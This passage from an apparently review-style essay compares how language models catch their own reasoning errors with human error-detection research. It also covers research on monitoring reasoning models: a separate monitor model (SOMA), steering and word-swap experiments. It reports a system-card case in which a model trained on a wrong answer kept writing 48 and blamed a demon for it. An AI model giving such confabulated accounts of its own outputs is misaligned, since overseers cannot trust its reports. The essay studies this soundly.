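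The small models trained in *Reviser* (2026), which can delete what they have just written, apparently learned to remove certain kinds of slip rather than any improbable token. The tokens they deleted had a median probability of 0.002 according to another model, GPT-2, compared with 0.085 for the tokens they kept, which is consistent with a mismatch detector. But when the researchers planted tokens with a GPT-2 probability below 0.01, the models deleted only 7 to 9 per cent of them. They deleted a planted token about 80 per cent of the time if it came from nearby text and repeated one of the four tokens before it.

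### Can a model catch its own best guess?

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Gemma 3 27B answered about 7,200 trivia questions with greedy decoding, so none of its errors could come from random sampling. It then judged its answers and rejected 32 per cent of the wrong ones but only 2 per cent of the right ones. So a single network can detect some errors that its own preferences produced.

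On trivia questions, a purely first-order system could judge its answer probably wrong without having a better one, because with many possible answers the most likely may have a probability of only 0.3. The researchers say such a system could not do this, because its confidence is always highest for the answer it chose. But the highest confidence has to be at least one half only when there are two options. Greedy decoding also picks the most likely token at each position, which doesn't always produce the most likely complete answer.

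Their measurements are more convincing than this argument. If the model rejected answers because it had only weakly favoured them, the probabilities it gave the answer tokens should predict which wrong answers it rejected. Those probabilities did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.48, while the model's stated confidence scored 0.74. A probe on the hidden state at the line break after the answer scored 0.96, even though the model computes that state before it reaches the instruction to check.

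The researchers showed that this state can affect the judgement. Replacing the answer's tokens with averages cut the model's d′ from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring only the original hidden state at the line break raised it to 0.89. Removing only that state had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same information.

Their explanation is that producing an answer resembles recalling a name, while judging it resembles recognising one. Someone who can't recall a country's capital may still know that a suggested city is wrong. This gives the model a partly separate signal in Fleming and Daw's sense, but the signal may reflect only how well the answer fits the question, which is all that the content reading requires. The model was also better at judging wrong answers that the researchers supplied, with a d′ of at least 2.57 compared with 1.67 for its own answers. This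 is unsurprising, since its own wrong answers are the ones it found most plausible.

The researchers suggest that reasoning models use this signal to trigger backtracking, but they tested two models without reasoning traces, and only when a prompt asked for a check.

In simpler tasks, choice and confidence seem to come from one signal. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) gave models two-way visual choices, such as which of two patches had the higher contrast, and measured the gap between the model's scores for the two answers. Among equally hard images, the model was more likely to be right when the gap was wider. As the images became easier, the gap widened when the model was right and, in the model they report in most detail, narrowed when it was wrong. The first-order account predicts this pattern, but Fleming and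 Daw had shown that the other two accounts do too, so the pattern doesn't distinguish between the three.

The gap was still useful. When the models were allowed to abstain, they withheld the answers with narrow gaps, and their accuracy on the rest was nearly perfect. But the gap always favours the answer the model gives, so although it can indicate doubt, it can never show that the other answer was better.

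### Circuits that check

Some researchers have looked inside models for the parts that do the checking. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, the number game from Section 4, using DeepSeek's method. The model learned to write one attempt after another and label each, for example "(not 28)" or "(this works)".

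The analysis focused on attention heads, which let the computation at one position draw on earlier positions. When the model reached a correct solution, 33 of its 576 heads gave at least a tenth of their attention to the target number in the prompt. Switching off all 33, or a particular set of three, almost always stopped the model from recognising a correct solution. It labelled the right answer a failure and kept searching.

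Checking in this model depends on parts that researchers can locate, and a similar mechanism existed before the reinforcement learning. But these parts compare a result with a number given in the prompt, just as the four-queens program tests a square. Lee and colleagues chose a task whose prompt includes the target, and they don't claim to have found the whole mechanism. When they intervened in a 14-billion-parameter general reasoning model, it usually mislabelled the solution and then corrected itself with a sentence beginning "Wait", so larger models probably have other ways of checking.

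A separate checking mechanism can also be a handicap. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) tested four small non-reasoning models on short word problems with worked solutions, some of which contained errors, such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." The models identified errors like this one with about 60 to 99 per cent accuracy. They relied heavily on "consistency heads", which respond to whether the digits of the sum match those of the final answer.

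If 16 appeared in both places in the solution, the digits matched and the models usually missed the error. Qwen-2.5-1.5B had an accuracy of only 12 per cent on these cases, although all four models could compute 5 + 8 perfectly. Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the failure to the order of the computations. The models compare digits in their middle layers, before the correct sum appears clearly in higher ones. When the researchers copied a hidden state from layer 22 into layer 1, Qwen detected most of the errors it had missed.

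In Fleming and Daw's terms, the checking signal was separate from the computation of the sum, but its information about the right answer was poor. A signal can reliably detect errors only if it carries such information, and here the best information was in the part of the network that did the sum. These models were small, and the researchers had written the errors for them, but the result resembles the blind spot (Section 5), where models also failed to use knowledge they had.

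### A second model as the monitor

Engineers can fully separate the monitor from the reasoning by using a second model. In Qian, Shi and colleagues' *SOMA* (2026), a fast model called Jev monitors a reasoning model. Jev reads a passage and a statement about it, and returns only the probability that the statement is true. Roughly every 256 tokens, the reasoning model pauses and Jev assesses a statement, for example, that the reasoning has reached a final answer but keeps re-verifying it without naming a specific concern.

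A controller adds up the evidence with the rule

S ← max(0, S + ln(p / (1 − p)))

so that a p above one half raises S and a p below it lowers S. When S first becomes positive, the controller inserts a reminder into the trace and resets S to zero. If S then reaches a threshold, the controller ends the reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, the threshold for this kind of over-checking was 0.25. If Jev returned 0.8, the model would get a reminder, and if it returned 0.6 at the next pause, S would be 0.41 and the controller would step in.

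This cut the tokens Qwen3-8B used by 36 per cent, while its average accuracy rose from 91.0 to 91.3 per cent. On one of the five benchmarks, accuracy fell from 96.2 to 94.8 per cent. With a different statement, the system also made Qwen3-8B and a distilled DeepSeek model decline unanswerable questions more often, by 17 and 21 percentage points.

Qian and colleagues base their design on Nelson and Narens's distinction, with a monitor, a controller and a process that these two regulate. But the monitor, Jev, reads only the visible text, so it has the same access to the reasoning as any outsider. It also doesn't look for wrong steps. The researchers chose statements that can be judged from the trace, unlike the correctness of an answer. The design shows that a completely separate monitor can be useful even though separation doesn't give it access to the reasoner's hidden states.

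### Separate in place, in time or in function

A model can detect its own errors without a monitor located apart from the reasoning, and having such a monitor doesn't guarantee that it will. Gemma detected some errors in its best guesses using a single network, whereas the small models that Bertolazzi and colleagues studied had a distinct checking mechanism that missed obvious errors.

Separating the monitor from the reasoning in time comes more naturally to a reasoning model, because each new token brings another round of computation. *Neural evidence accumulation persists after choice to inform metacognitive judgments* reports that, similarly, evidence keeps accumulating in people's brains after a choice, even without further sensory input, and that their later judgements of the choice draw on it. This is what the post-decisional account describes, and a reasoning model that writes out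 a check could benefit from a second look in the same way.

How much a model gains from re-checking its own work depends on whether the re-check repeats the original mistake. If a model gets 10 per cent of its steps wrong and each re-check independently has a 10 per cent chance of failing, only 1 per cent of steps stay wrong. If the re-check repeats a mistake 80 per cent of the time, 8 per cent stay wrong. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) suggests that the second case may be common. It found that when a similar decision comes up again in a trace, the model tends to make the same choice, and at low randomness settings this can trap it in a loop. Sampling more randomly reduced the looping but would also produce more sampling errors. Checking by a different method is a better remedy, as in the pencil trace, where the model checks 7 × 12 by adding the two shelves.

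Functional separation depends on what a process is about. Lee's attention heads compare numbers, so they work at the object level, even though researchers can distinguish them from the rest of the network. Jev's statement about needless re-verification is about reasoning, so it belongs to the meta level, but the reasoning is another model's. Self-monitoring would require a process that is about the system's own reasoning and has evidence that could contradict it.

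Fleming and Daw's second-order account is compatible with both self-monitoring and re-evaluation of content. They describe its calculation as equivalent to judging another person's choice, which seems to favour the content reading. But the calculation also uses estimates of how reliable the deciding process is (σ_act) and how far the judge's evidence overlaps with it (ρ). If those estimates are wrong, for example because the judge applies another person's to its own choices, it will be systematically over- or underconfident even if it assesses the evidence about the world perfectly. A language model would be doing more than rereading if it adjusted its confidence in a step according to how often its own steps of that kind go wrong.

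## How do people detect their own errors, with and without awareness?

Psychologists have studied how people catch their own errors since the 1960s, mostly with tasks so easy that anyone with time to think would get every answer right. A participant might press a left-hand key for one letter and a right-hand key for another, hundreds of times, as fast as possible. Errors then come from haste or wandering attention, not ignorance. Shalgi and Deouell (2013), in *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?*, call such errors slips and distinguish them from mistakes, which people make because they lack the information or method to get the answer right. Typing "teh" is a slip, and guessing the wrong spelling of an unfamiliar word is a mistake. People have what they need to detect a slip, but a mistake is hard to detect without the information or method they lacked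 when they made it.

Rabbitt (1966) timed people's responses in tasks with four or ten possible answers. People corrected their errors 100 to 150 milliseconds faster than they made comparable correct responses. If they had started over, the corrections would have taken at least as long as ordinary responses. More probably, they were still processing the stimulus when they responded, and reached the right answer slightly too late to prevent the error.

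Rabbitt also found that the first correct response after a correction was slower than usual. Psychologists call this post-error slowing and disagree about why it happens. Niessen, Wickert and colleagues (2026) explain in *Characterizing the behavioural correlates of error awareness* that people may slow down because they are being more careful, or because an error is a rare event that disrupts whatever they do next.

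### Two responses in the brain

Electrodes on the scalp pick up small voltage changes produced by the brain. The effect of one key press is too small to distinguish from noise, so researchers align many recordings to the moment of the response and average them. The average for errors differs from the average for correct responses in two ways.

The error-related negativity is a dip in voltage over the front and centre of the head that peaks 50 to 100 milliseconds after a wrong response. Correct responses produce a smaller dip. Most researchers trace the error-related negativity to the medial frontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, and often to a part of it called the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex. The error positivity is a slower rise in voltage over the centre and back of the head, between about 200 and 500 milliseconds after the error. Its source is less certain, and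 *Error Awareness Revisited* (Wessel, Danielmeier and Ullsperger, 2011) describes the results of attempts to locate it as rather mixed.

The error-related negativity begins at about the moment of the response. Shalgi and Deouell point out that this is too early for it to depend on feeling the finger move or seeing the result. The signal must draw on information already inside the brain, such as a copy of the command sent to the muscles.

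### Errors that people correct without noticing

People usually know when they have pressed the wrong key, so to study errors that people might miss, Nieuwenhuis, Ridderinkhof and colleagues (2001) used eye movements in *Error-related brain potentials are differentially related to awareness of response errors*. When a circle flashed on one side of a screen, 15 students had to look at the other side. A sudden flash tends to attract the eyes, and the students looked the wrong way on nearly a fifth of trials. A second after the flash, a cross marked where they should be looking, and they pressed a key if they thought they had looked at the circle first. An eye tracker recorded where they actually looked.

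| | Errors the students reported | Errors they did not report |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all trials | 7.4% | 11.2% |
| Time taken to correct the error | 314 ms | 200 ms |
| Error-related negativity | Clear | Clear, with no reliable difference in size |
| Error positivity | Large | Much smaller |
| Reaction time on the next correct trial (323 ms for correct trials overall) | 349 ms | 321 ms |

The students reported only about 40 per cent of their errors, yet their eyes moved on to the right place after about 97 per cent of all errors. They corrected unreported errors faster than reported ones, and slowed down afterwards only if they had noticed the error. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues concluded that the brain has two monitoring processes. The early one produces the error-related negativity whether or not the person is aware of the error, while the later one produces the error positivity and is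 associated with awareness.

The corrections alone don't show that anything in the brain detected the errors. The students may have prepared the correct movement while the flash was pulling their eyes the wrong way, then made both movements in turn. Some researchers think this is why people miss such errors, because if attention goes straight to the correct side while the eyes go the other way, the person experiences a correct but slightly slow movement. The case for unconscious detection therefore rests mainly on the error-related negativity.

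### Did people really fail to notice?

Shalgi and Deouell counted eleven later studies that found a similar error-related negativity for noticed and unnoticed errors, and six that found a larger one for noticed errors. Wessel and colleagues' study is among the six, although it used the same kind of eye-movement task. Its 17 participants had to say after every trial whether they had made an error, and they reported 62 per cent of their errors. The error-related negativity was larger for reported errors, both in this experiment and in a second one with a slightly different display and timing. A larger error-related negativity also went with a quicker report.

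One explanation for the conflict is that many errors in the "unnoticed" group were half-noticed. In many experiments, people press a button only when they think they have made an error. Kirschner, Humann and colleagues (2020), in *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness*, say this may discourage people from reporting errors they are unsure about. If fully unnoticed errors produced a response of 2 units and half-noticed ones a response of 8, and 60 per cent of unreported errors were half-noticed, the average response to unreported errors would be 5.6. A signal that depends heavily on awareness would then seem to occur without it. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues had low false-alarm rates, which suggests that their students reported errors only when fairly sure. They conceded that a yes-or-no answer was too crude to show degrees of confidence.

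Shalgi and Deouell had people judge whether each response was right and then bet money on that judgement, to separate half-noticed errors from the rest. When people had made an error but bet heavily that they were right, the error-related negativity was no larger than the dip that follows a confident correct response. It was largest when they bet heavily that they had made an error, and in between when they bet little. Shalgi and Deouell concluded that brain recordings provided no clear evidence that people process errors unconsciously.

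Betting may introduce the opposite problem. Someone who is certain that a wrong answer is right may have misread the stimulus or lost track of the task. That is a mistake rather than a slip, because nothing in her brain represents the right answer. Misreading seems to have affected the error signal in an earlier experiment with faint letters. After some correct responses, people were sure they had been wrong, presumably because they had misread the letter, and these responses produced a large error-related negativity. Shalgi and Deouell used clearly visible objects, which makes misreading less likely, but a lapse of attention could have the same effect.

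Niessen and colleagues raise a similar worry about tasks that make stimuli hard to see in order to produce more undetected errors. People may be guessing in these tasks. Someone who is guessing has no clear idea of the right answer, so they are unlikely to report an error or produce much of an error-related negativity. Unreported errors would then occur with a weak error-related negativity even if neither caused the other.

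Half-noticed errors in the unnoticed group therefore make the error-related negativity look independent of awareness, while guesses make it look dependent on awareness. The eye-movement task largely avoids guessing because the eyes nearly always end up in the right place, but its results also disagree. Those studies tested 15 and 17 people, and samples that small can easily miss a modest difference. When two researchers combined brain scans from 56 people, they found more activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex after noticed errors than after unnoticed ones, although one of the original studies had found no difference.

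The answer may also depend on how researchers measure the signal. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Error-related negativity and error awareness in a Go/No-go task*, found a similar error-related negativity whether or not people were aware of their errors, but stronger brain rhythms of 4 to 8 cycles a second after the errors they were aware of. On balance, the early response probably grows with awareness. It is still unclear whether any of it remains when a person is completely unaware of the error.

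### Awareness without the early response

The evidence is better on the reverse question, whether people can be aware of an error without an error-related negativity. In *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*, Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025) designed a task in which people could know they were wrong without knowing the right answer. Each display had a target letter with three copies of another letter on either side. Participants pressed one of three keys for the target and ignored the surrounding letters, which always called for a different key. On two thirds of trials, a meaningless pattern replaced the target after 133 or 250 milliseconds. On the other third, the pattern appeared without a target.

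The researchers had told participants that pressing the key for the surrounding letters was always an error. When there was no target, people still pressed that key 31 per cent of the time. Those who were good at detecting such errors reported 82 per cent of them, about the same as the 84 per cent they reported when the target was visible. When there was no target and they pressed one of the other two keys, they correctly said 93 per cent of the time that they didn't know whether they were right.

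With a visible target, these errors lowered the voltage by an average of 1.25 microvolts (millionths of a volt) compared with correct responses. Without one, the difference was 0.08 microvolts, indistinguishable from zero. The error positivity was almost as large without a visible target (2.43 microvolts) as with one (2.75). Dumsky and colleagues conclude that people can become aware of an error without the early signal.

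The conclusion is plausible but less secure than these figures suggest. No response is correct when there is no target, so the researchers compared errors on those trials with correct responses from trials with a 133-millisecond target. When they used the 250-millisecond trials instead, they found a small but statistically significant negativity, which they attribute to differences between the two sets of correct responses. A direct test of whether hiding the target affected the two brain signals differently narrowly missed statistical significance. The results also come from only 21 of the 33 people tested. The other 12 reported fewer than 40 per cent of their errors when there was no target, although they detected errors about as well as the others when there was one.

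Maier, Di Gregorio and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling*, tested seven men with lesions in the rostral anterior cingulate cortex, which lies in front of the dorsal part, and the neighbouring frontal cortex. They compared them with seven men who had brain damage outside the frontal lobes and seven healthy men. In each of 512 trials, participants had to press a key for the direction of a central arrow and ignore the arrows above and below it. They then said whether their response was "giusto" (correct) or "sbagliato" (wrong).

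| | Frontal lesions | Lesions elsewhere | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early voltage difference between errors and correct responses | −1.8 microvolts | −10.6 microvolts | −9.6 microvolts |
| Accuracy of error reports (50 is chance, 100 is perfect) | 97.7 | 97.7 | 99.0 |
| Change in accuracy on the trial after an error | −1.8 points | +3.5 points | +3.7 points |

The patients with frontal lesions distinguished their errors from their correct responses as well as the other groups did, although their early brain response hardly differed between the two. Their error positivity was normal, and they spontaneously corrected errors about as often as the others. Unlike the other groups, they didn't become more accurate after an error, though they slowed down just as much. Maier and colleagues infer that the early brain response helps people adjust their behaviour but isn't needed for awareness of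 errors.

The patients still produced an early dip after errors, about the same size as in the other groups, but they produced a similar dip after correct responses, so it no longer distinguished the two well. If the dip made people aware of errors, the patients should often have reported errors they hadn't made, and they didn't. However, the groups were very small, and error reports were close to perfect in all three, so the task may have been too easy to reveal a mild impairment.

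### What does the early response measure?

The oldest explanation of the error-related negativity is that a dedicated mechanism in the brain compares the response a person made with the one she intended, and the signal reflects the size of the mismatch. Two other explanations do not involve such a comparison.

On the conflict account, the signal arises when two responses compete. After a hasty wrong response, continued processing of the stimulus activates the right response while the wrong one is still active. In a simple version, conflict is the product of the two activations. If the right response has an activation of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1 just after a correct response, conflict is 0.09. If the wrong response is still at 0.6 just after an error and the right one has risen to 0.7, conflict is 0.42. This process does not need to represent that an error has occurred. Conflict is high when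 errors are likely, so the brain can use it as a warning.

The other account is based on learning from rewards. A person expects a certain outcome, and the signal reflects how far the actual outcome falls short:

shortfall = expected outcome − actual outcome

If a right response counts as 1 and an error as 0, an error falls 0.9 short of expectation for someone who expects to be right 90 per cent of the time, and 0.5 short for someone who expects to be right half the time. On this account, the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, register that things have gone worse than expected and send a signal to the anterior cingulate cortex, which uses it to adjust how the person chooses later responses.

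Both accounts can explain much of the evidence. Some researchers argued that conflict should be greatest when people are unsure of their answer, whereas the error-related negativity is larger when they are sure they were wrong. Shalgi and Deouell reply that a person may be torn between two responses when she presses the key but have resolved the conflict by the time she judges her answer. They conclude that the results don't show which account is right.

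Dumsky and colleagues note that in all of the accounts, the early signal depends on some representation of the correct response. This would explain why they didn't find the signal when there was no target. The conflict account is especially relevant to self-monitoring, because competition between two of a person's own responses is information about how she produced her answer, not about the letters on the screen. This competition resembles the gap between a model's most probable token and the sampled one (Section 1).

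### How does a person become aware of an error?

According to the leading account of error awareness, people notice an error when the evidence for it, which builds up after the response, passes a threshold. *Error awareness and the insula* describes how this evidence can come from activity in the medial frontal cortex, from the sight or feel of an action that didn't go as expected, and from changes in the body. Wessel and colleagues found that people's hearts slowed after errors they noticed but not after those they missed, and that their pupils widened more after noticed errors. Klein, Danielmeier and Ullsperger (2013) write in *Editorial for E-Book* that it is still debated whether such changes help to produce awareness or result from it.

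On this account, the error positivity reflects how much evidence has built up. The best support comes from an experiment in which people pressed a button as soon as they realised they had made an error. The error positivity was timed more closely to the button press than to the error, and researchers could use its size to predict the press before it happened.

If evidence comes from several sources, people can still detect errors when one is missing. The patients with frontal lesions could have relied on other cues, and Dumsky's participants could have relied on the rule about the surrounding letters. This account also helps explain why 12 people rarely reported errors when there was no target. Their average error positivity was smaller than the others'. It should have been just as large if they had gathered as much evidence but demanded more before reporting an error, so they probably gathered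 less, perhaps because they ignored the rule or didn't notice which key they had pressed.

Maier and colleagues favour a narrower explanation, in which people detect an error when continued processing of the stimulus leads them to a different response from the one they made. This fits the fact that their patients corrected errors normally. It can't easily explain what Dumsky's participants did, because without a target there was no right answer for them to reach.

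### Correcting, reporting and asking

Detecting an error, correcting it and being able to report it don't always go together. The students in the eye-movement task corrected errors that they didn't report, while Dumsky's participants reported errors that they had no means of correcting. So whether a person corrects an error is weak evidence of whether she knows she made it.

Researchers use the term "error detection" in different ways, which can hide whether people were aware of their errors. Yin, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Bases of Unconscious Error Detection in a Chinese Anagram Solution Task*, use it for cases where the brain registers an error and the person is unaware of it, while Niessen and colleagues use it for errors that people report. In the broad sense, error detection covers any process that responds differently to errors, whether or not the person can report them.

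Klein, Ullsperger and Danielmeier (2013) observe in *Assessing error awareness without relying on introspective judgment?* that every study of error awareness has required people to signal their errors. Researchers would like to infer awareness directly from the error positivity, but their evidence that it accompanies awareness comes from sorting errors by what people reported. When it appears without a report, they can't tell whether the person was partly aware. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues found a small error positivity after unreported errors and suggested that the students had sometimes been partly aware but had decided not to press the key to report the error.

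Asking people about their errors also has drawbacks. They may briefly notice an error but forget it before the question comes, which in the eye-movement task was a second after the flash. The question can also change what researchers are trying to measure, since both brain responses tend to be larger when people have to judge their own accuracy.

A person's report of an error can be accurate without showing how she knew. Researchers check such reports against a record of what she did. When the target was visible, Dumsky's good detectors reported 85 per cent of their errors and wrongly reported an error after only 0.5 per cent of correct responses. But when there was no target, anyone who knew the rule and could see the screen and keyboard would have reached the same verdict. In the eye-movement task, the students missed three in five of their errors, and an observer with the eye tracker's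 recording would have done much better.

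## Which kind of human error detection does machine revision resemble?

A reasoning trace is closer to typing, talking or solving a problem aloud than to a single key press. A key press takes less than a second and leaves nothing to reread, whereas a trace takes much longer to write, and the model can still access the earlier lines while it writes later ones. People who are typing, talking or solving a problem aloud can likewise perceive what they have produced so far and go back over it.

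### What typists see and what they type

Logan and Crump (2010), in *Cognitive Illusions of Authorship Reveal Hierarchical Error Detection in Skilled Typists*, had typists type words while a computer secretly corrected some of their errors on the screen and inserted errors into some words they had typed correctly. The researchers compared what the typists reported with how fast they continued typing.

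| What the typist typed | What the screen showed | What she reported | Her typing speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error | The correct word | No error | Slower |
| The correct word | An error | An error of her own | No slowing |

The typists took credit for the computer's corrections and blame for its errors, but their typing speed followed what they had actually typed. Logan and Crump concluded that typists detect errors through an outer loop, which works with words and relies on the screen, and an inner loop, which tracks individual keystrokes.

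So a person can sincerely but wrongly say "I made a mistake" because of what she has read. A reasoning model is in a similar position when it gives 7 a higher probability than 6 but the program draws a 6 (Section 1), because the program has in effect inserted the error. If the model then wrote "I miscounted", it would be accepting blame as the typists did. The counterpart of the inner loop would be a process that could still compare the 7 with the text.

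### Swapping a model's words

The closest machine version of the typing study is *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026). Cetoli had 19 open models answer simple factual questions and, whenever a model wrote "the", replaced it with an unrelated word such as "scarf" before the model continued. Three of the models then classified all the replies by majority vote.

The models remarked on the odd word in 1 to 46 per cent of replies, depending on the model. In fewer than one reply in a thousand, they said that a word had been substituted, and in at least one of those they placed the substitution in the user's question. Otherwise they called the word a typo or a joke, or apologised for it. After "rowboat" appeared in an answer about the days of the week, one model said it had meant to write "That's all!"

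Cetoli also measured surprisal, which is −ln p for a token the model gave probability p. In all 19 models, average surprisal was higher after a swap than in an undisturbed answer, by 0.06 to 0.54. A rise of 0.54 means the probability of a typical token fell by about 40 per cent. The model with the largest rise remarked on only 13 per cent of the swaps, so Cetoli concludes that being disturbed by a swap and commenting on it are different capacities.

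This resembles the split between the typists' speed and their reports, but the typists slowed down only after their own errors. Surprisal would probably also rise if "rowboat" appeared in someone else's text, since an odd word makes the next words harder to predict, but Cetoli didn't test this. The swaps were also much more disruptive than a typing error, making between 62 and 97 per cent of replies incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word. Unlike the typists, the models were never asked whether anything was wrong.

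*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) provides better evidence of an internal response to authorship. Five models of roughly 27 to 72 billion parameters read one another's answers to the same 20 prompts, and each model's next-token probabilities were most concentrated when it read its own. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and in a large model that had received only basic training. The researchers concede that a model may be recognising its own style. A person also finds her own handwriting easier to read than a stranger's, but she can't tell from this whether she was concentrating when she wrote it.

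Asvin G. and Lindsey then asked one of these models, Llama-3.1-70B, whether someone else had written the opening of its reply. When told to think of a food and given the opening "Haggis is", it usually answered yes. After the reply was complete, they replaced the model's stored record of the prompt with its record of a different one, "Describe haggis", and the model no longer reported interference. The part of this change that involved the model's internal measure of surprise had no effect on its answer by itself, while the rest had the full effect. So, as with the typists, the model's silent response and its report seem to rely on different mechanisms.

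But the two mechanisms don't correspond neatly to the typists' loops. The typists' reports followed the screen, whereas Llama's depended on what it had stored when it read the question. Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret this stored information as a record of what the model intended to write about. A simpler interpretation is that the model was checking whether the opening suited the question, since the new record makes "Haggis is" a good answer. This doesn't explain everything, because haggis is also a reasonable answer to "think of a food". To treat it as suspect, the model needed some information about what it would have chosen, although it could have worked that out afresh.

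### Listening to oneself speak

Willem Levelt (1983), in *Monitoring and Self-Repair in Speech*, studied how people correct themselves while describing patterns of coloured dots. He proposed that speakers catch their errors with the same system they use to understand other people. This system processes both the words they say aloud and their inner speech, the form words take before people say them. Monitoring inner speech could explain very early repairs, such as when a speaker says only the "v" of "vertical" before changing to "horizontal", because she stops too soon to have recognised the word by ear.

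Nozari, Dell and Schwartz (2011), in *Is Comprehension Necessary for Error Detection?*, proposed instead that speakers catch errors in inner speech through conflict, much as in the conflict account of the brain's early response to errors (Section 8). If "cat" and "dog" are almost equally active as someone names a picture, that competition itself warns her of a possible error, without her having to listen to her inner speech. Their evidence came from people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, whose ability to detect their own errors depended on how well they could produce speech, not on how well they could understand it.

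Roelofs (2020), in *Self-Monitoring in Speaking*, defends the comprehension account. The account can accommodate some of the evidence from aphasia, because people may understand speech well and still miss their own errors if they lack the attention that checking requires. It is harder for the account to explain why someone who understands speech poorly would detect her own errors well.

The two sides disagree about how speakers catch errors before saying them. But as Roelofs notes, Nozari and colleagues accept that speakers may use comprehension to monitor what they say aloud. So under both accounts, people may catch errors by taking in their own output, which is also how models catch them, according to the content reading. Psychologists call this self-monitoring, but in the sense used here it is re-evaluation of content by the person who produced it.

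However, Levelt's speaker knows that "a vertical line" is wrong because she can compare it with what she meant to say. A listener who couldn't see the pattern would have no reason to object to the phrase. A model correcting "3 + 4 = 6" needs no such comparison, because the sum is false whatever anyone meant. It would resemble Levelt's speakers more closely if it rejected a line that was true and sensible but wasn't what it had been about to write.

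Some models seem to do something like this in the "bread" experiment (Section 7). *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that the timing of the intervention mattered. Claude did not become readier to accept "bread" as intended if the researchers added the word's representation only when they asked about it. When Claude did accept the word, it made up a reason for thinking of it, so its explanation was no more reliable than those of Cetoli's models.

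### Writing 48 when the answer is 24

The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, describes the model rejecting its own answer during training. On a geometry problem, it repeatedly calculated that a triangle's area was 24 square centimetres but kept giving the answer as 48. It wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident", suggested that a demon had possessed it, and finally answered 48. Anthropic calls this behaviour "answer thrashing".

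Anthropic traced the cause to an error in the training data, which had rewarded the model for answering 48 when the correct answer was 24. Its researchers found a pattern in the model's hidden states that promotes the answer 48 and was already active while the model was reading the problem. A tool that translates hidden states into words described one of them as recognition of a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48. Anthropic often saw thrashing where the training answer was wrong, but saw no such distress in ordinary pilot use.

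On the self-monitoring reading, the model detected that something other than its reasoning was producing the 48. The model's remark that it wrote the 48 by accident is accurate in one respect, because the number didn't come from the calculation. The situation also resembles the conflict that Nozari and colleagues describe, in which two answers compete. Anthropic found that another pattern, associated with apologising for misspeaking or mistyping, was active in many of these traces.

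On the content reading, the trace contains all the model needed. A calculation gives 24, but the model then writes 48 on several lines, so any reader could conclude that the writer keeps putting down the wrong number. Someone continuing the text might well add an exasperated remark about possessed fingers. The pattern linked to apologies fits this reading equally well, since it would be active whenever the model produces that kind of remark.

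The details slightly favour re-evaluation of content. The model accurately described what was visible in the trace but blamed a demon and its fingers, although its hidden states apparently contained the real cause, a memorised answer. By contrast, a person who keeps dialling an old phone number may say "I keep dialling the old one", and she usually knows why. However, the model's wrong explanation doesn't rule out self-monitoring, because a process could respond to a conflict between two answers without information about where either came from.

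In another experiment, researchers adjusted the hidden states of Llama-3.3-70B so that it drifted off topic, and it sometimes recovered with a remark such as "Wait, that's not right". *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) analyses 146 of these recoveries. Internal patterns associated with self-correction were elevated throughout the off-topic passage and began to decline as the remark approached, so the model was responding to the drift before it mentioned it. But all 146 passages ended in a correction, so the analysis can't show whether the patterns were just as active when the model never recovered. The patterns may also indicate only that the text is off topic, which a reader could see.

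### Solving problems aloud

In *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving*, Allwood and Montgomery (1982) asked people to think aloud while they solved two statistics problems. The participants detected 25 of their 56 errors, and about half of those they detected were computational. Most often, they caught an error by noticing that a calculation had given an extreme value. In *Error Detection Processes in Statistical Problem Solving*, Allwood (1984) distinguished three ways people come to doubt their work. They may run a general check without suspecting anything, notice that something looks odd without knowing what is wrong, or spot a particular error at once.

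All three have counterparts in reasoning traces. Re-checks of easy results look like general checks. DeepSeek-R1's discovery that part of a triangle had a larger area than the whole (Section 2) is a case of noticing an extreme value, and changing 6 to 7 in the pencil trace is a case of spotting a particular error. None of these requires knowing how the solver reached the result. A tutor reading the page would also notice an impossible area if she knew roughly what size of answer to expect.

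Allwood and Montgomery told another group to check each step after completing it, which eliminated nine errors. Like models, people can find some errors they had missed when asked to check.

*Meta-Reasoning* (Ackerman and Thompson, 2017) reviews evidence that, when nothing looks odd, people's decision to reconsider depends on feelings that accompany their reasoning. In a typical experiment, people give the first answer that comes to mind, rate how right it feels and then take as long as they like to reconsider. When the first answer feels less right, they spend longer on it and are more likely to change it. Answers that come easily tend to feel right (Section 1), so people may never reconsider them, even when they are wrong.

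The feeling of rightness is the clearest human case of self-monitoring that directs revision, though it often directs it badly. The nearest machine finding is that next-token entropy is somewhat higher just before a reasoning model reconsiders (Section 5). The link is weak, and problem difficulty may explain it. Difficulty also influences the feeling of rightness in people, but researchers have separated the two by changing how easy a problem is to process without changing what it asks, for example by printing it in a hard-to-read font.

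### Whose argument is it?

People also judge the same reasoning differently depending on whose they think it is. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) asked 237 people to choose answers to five short logic problems and justify each choice. The participants then saw each problem again, with an answer and argument attributed to another person, and could change their own answer. For one problem, the researchers told participants they had given an answer other than their real one, and presented their real answer and argument as someone else's.

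About half of the participants said afterwards that they had noticed the switch. Of those who hadn't, 56 per cent rejected their own argument. They rejected 66 per cent of their arguments for wrong answers and 41 per cent of those for right answers, so they were fairly good at telling the two apart.

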